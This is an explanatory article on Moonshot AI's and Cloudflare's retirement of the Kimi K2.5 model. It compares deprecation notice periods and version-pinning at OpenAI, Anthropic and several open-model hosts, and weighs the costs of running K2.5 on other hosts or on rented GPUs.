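Moonshot AI kept K2.5 on its own service 93 days longer than Cloudflare planned to. It announced the retirement on the social network Weibo on 24 August, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面Kimi K2.5本月底退役，2.8万亿参数K3已全面接棒* (2026), a Chinese news report. K3 had come out in July. Moonshot switched K2.5 off at 16:00 on 31 August, and requests began to return a 404 error.

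That is only seven days' notice, counting from the Weibo post. Some customers may have known earlier, because SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot closed K2.5 to newly registered users after K3's launch. Tencent's cloud service took K2.5 offline on the same day. Tencent recommended K2.6 as the replacement in CloudBase's *Notice on the Offline of Kimi-K2.5 Model*.

Moonshot recommended K3, which costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This is five times the price of K2.5, a much larger increase than the one Cloudflare warned about. Moonshot returned an error for K2.5 requests instead of redirecting them, so customers paid the higher price only if they chose to switch.

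Moonshot may now be doing the same with K2.6. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that new customers lost access to K2.6 and K2.7 Code on 31 October, and that Moonshot plans to retire both at the end of December. Moonshot's own pages don't confirm this. Moonshot AI's *Model List* still listed K2.6 as current on 24 October, with no end date, but that was a week before the reported cut-off, so it doesn't refute the report. The plan is plausible because it would repeat what Moonshot did with K2.5.

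Even if the report is right, Moonshot's decision wouldn't have ended K2.6 on Workers AI, because Cloudflare ran its own copy of the weights on its own GPUs and didn't send those requests to Moonshot. The "Proxied" Kimi listings could be an exception if Moonshot is the outside provider behind them. In any case, Cloudflare's date came about six weeks earlier.

It is unclear whether Cloudflare kept to that date. A price listing from Enterprise DNA, with data up to 25 November, still lists K2.6 on Cloudflare at the usual price. That entry could easily be out of date, like the K2.5 row in Cloudflare's own price list.

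Hosts of closed models also set their own retirement dates. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, will drop six models on 14 December, a month after announcing it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Copilot streicht sechs Modelle zum 14. Dezember* that Anthropic still offers two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on its own service. Kimi K3 is the only one of the six for which GitHub hasn't named a replacement.

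### OpenAI and Anthropic

| | Notice | Requests to the old ID | Can the retirement alone raise the price? | Fixed versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloudflare, K2.5 | 22 days | Redirected to K2.6 | Yes | No dated ID |
| Cloudflare, K2.6 | 15 days | Fail | No | No dated ID |
| Moonshot, K2.5 | 7 days from the Weibo post | Fail | No | No dated ID |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models | Fail | No | Dated IDs for many models |
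| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail | No | Dated IDs up to Claude 4.5 |

OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, such as those for programming. Models with "preview" in their name may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises against relying on them for important work. It can also shorten any of these periods for safety or legal reasons.

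OpenAI doesn't always seem to meet its own standard for notice. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, but on 14 October it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January, three months later. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was less than the required notice. OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter period on its policy page.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days, but the six announcements since December 2025 gave only 60 to 62.

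Anthropic publishes an earliest retirement date for each model while it's still current. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but customers can plan around them when choosing a model. Cloudflare's launch announcement for K2.5 included no such date. A customer who had known in March that the model might last only ten weeks could have picked a different one.

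Anthropic says it retires models to have capacity for new ones. Cloudflare gave a similar reason, and the similarity is slight additional evidence that Cloudflare needed the GPUs.

Before retiring a model, OpenAI and Anthropic email the customers using it. OpenAI also includes a `shutdown_date` field in its list of models, which programs can check automatically. Anthropic lets customers download a record of the models each access key has used, which helps them find programs that still send the old ID.

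A fixed version name protects users from having a newer model substituted under the same name. OpenAI sells GPT-5 as `gpt-5`, which it can switch to a newer version, and as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, which identifies one particular version. Moonshot's old `kimi-latest` name made it clear that the model behind it could change. K2.5's ID looked like the name of a specific model, but the alias would have made it refer to K2.6.

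Dated versions still expire, and both GPT-5 names, dated and undated, stop working on 11 December. Customers who use the dated name can be sure that it will fail visibly instead of switching to a different model.

Moving to a new model can be just as awkward at these companies as at Cloudflare. Anthropic's newer Claude models reject non-default values of `temperature`, a common setting for how random the output is. A customer who moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 with a custom temperature gets a 400 error, which is much easier to diagnose than a reasoning switch that stops working without an error.

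The smaller hosts of open models also tend to return errors rather than redirect requests. Nebius' *Model Deprecations* (2026) states that Nebius does not reroute requests for the models it removed in June, including K2.5. DigitalOcean emails customers in advance and then returns a 404. Baseten switched K2.5 off on 24 July, and its *Model API Deprecation (GLM 5.1, GLM 5, Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super 120B)* warned that every request to the old ID would return an error.

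Returning errors for retired models doesn't spare customers repeated migrations, however. Baseten's *Model API Deprecation Notice (Kimi K2 0905, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek v3.2)* recommended K2.5 to customers of the models Baseten was dropping on 6 March. Those who switched to K2.5 had to move again 140 days later.

### How to keep using K2.5

When OpenAI shuts down a model, customers usually can't run it elsewhere because OpenAI never published the weights. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to offer those models again someday, but that doesn't help a customer whose program stops working when a model is retired. K2.5's weights are public, so Cloudflare's customers can run the model elsewhere.

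K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all use a modified MIT licence, which allows free commercial use. The main condition is that products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must credit the model. Larger hosts need a separate agreement for K3, but not for K2.5.

#### Another host

This is the easiest option. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to competing hosts, had eight hosts for K2.5 in September, according to its *MoonshotAI* page. By late November, Enterprise DNA listed prices from five hosts. The table compares those five hosts' prices for the coding agent's step used earlier (20,000 new input tokens, 80,000 cached and 1,000 output) and adds one cheap K2.6 host.

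| Model and host | Input, per million | Cached input | Output | One agent step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2.5, Novita | $0.57 | $0.095 | $2.85 | $0.0219 |
| K2.5, SiliconFlow | $0.50 | $0.15 | $2.50 | $0.0245 |
| K2.5, Atlas Cloud | $0.49 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.0283 |
| K2.5, Venice | $0.53 | $0.21 | $3.33 | $0.0307 |
| K2.5, Amazon Bedrock | $0.60 | None listed | $3.00 | $0.0630 |
| K2.6, Chutes | $0.39 | $0.039 | $1.80 | $0.0127 |

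Novita is the cheapest for this agent because its cached price is so low, even though its input price is almost the highest. Bedrock charges the same as Cloudflare did for new input and output, but without a cached discount it would cost this customer nearly three times as much as K2.5 did on Workers AI.

By November, K2.6 from Chutes cost a little over half of what K2.5 had cost on Cloudflare (last row). A customer who objected only to the price rise would have done better to switch to K2.6 and change hosts than to keep K2.5. Staying on K2.5 makes sense mainly for people who need its exact behaviour.

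Another host may not reproduce that behaviour exactly. On OpenRouter, five hosts scored between 84.8% and 87.5% on GPQA Diamond and between 70.0% and 73.7% on a test of tool use, though differences that small could be chance. Speed varied far more, from 9 to 48 tokens per second, and reasoning settings can have different names, so the customer would still have to test the new host.

It's also doubtful that these hosts will keep serving K2.5 for long. Its traffic on OpenRouter fell from 5.2 billion tokens a day on 19 September to 1.6 billion on 23 November. At the November rate, all the hosts together serve about 48 billion tokens a month through OpenRouter, less than half of what a single deployment like Cloudflare's would need to break even by the earlier estimate. The hosts have other customers and may run cheaper deployments, but I wouldn't build anything on K2.5 that has to last another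 year.

#### Rented GPUs or private hardware

Customers can avoid the next retirement by paying for dedicated hardware. Nebius's removal of K2.5 from its shared service did not affect its dedicated endpoints, and Baseten offered dedicated deployments to customers who wanted to keep the older Kimi weights. Customers can also rent GPUs and run the model themselves with free software such as vLLM or SGLang.

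Renting eight H100s at the earlier assumed rate of $2 an hour each costs about $11,500 a month, which would buy roughly 526,000 of the agent's steps from Novita. Renting is therefore cheaper only above about 17,500 steps a day, provided eight GPUs can handle that load and someone is available to fix them at night. Below that, the customer is paying extra for control, which may be worth it for a program that took months to validate.

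Buying the hardware also avoids the rental company's schedule, but the owner then has to keep eight expensive GPUs in use for years with a model that is already two generations old.

Saving the weights isn't quite enough to preserve the model's behaviour. On 29 January, two days after K2.5's release, Moonshot AI removed the default system prompt (standing instructions that the software adds to a conversation) because it could confuse users and cause unexpected behaviour. The weights did not change. Anyone who wants K2.5 to keep answering as it does today should also save the chat template, the settings and the exact version of the software that runs it.
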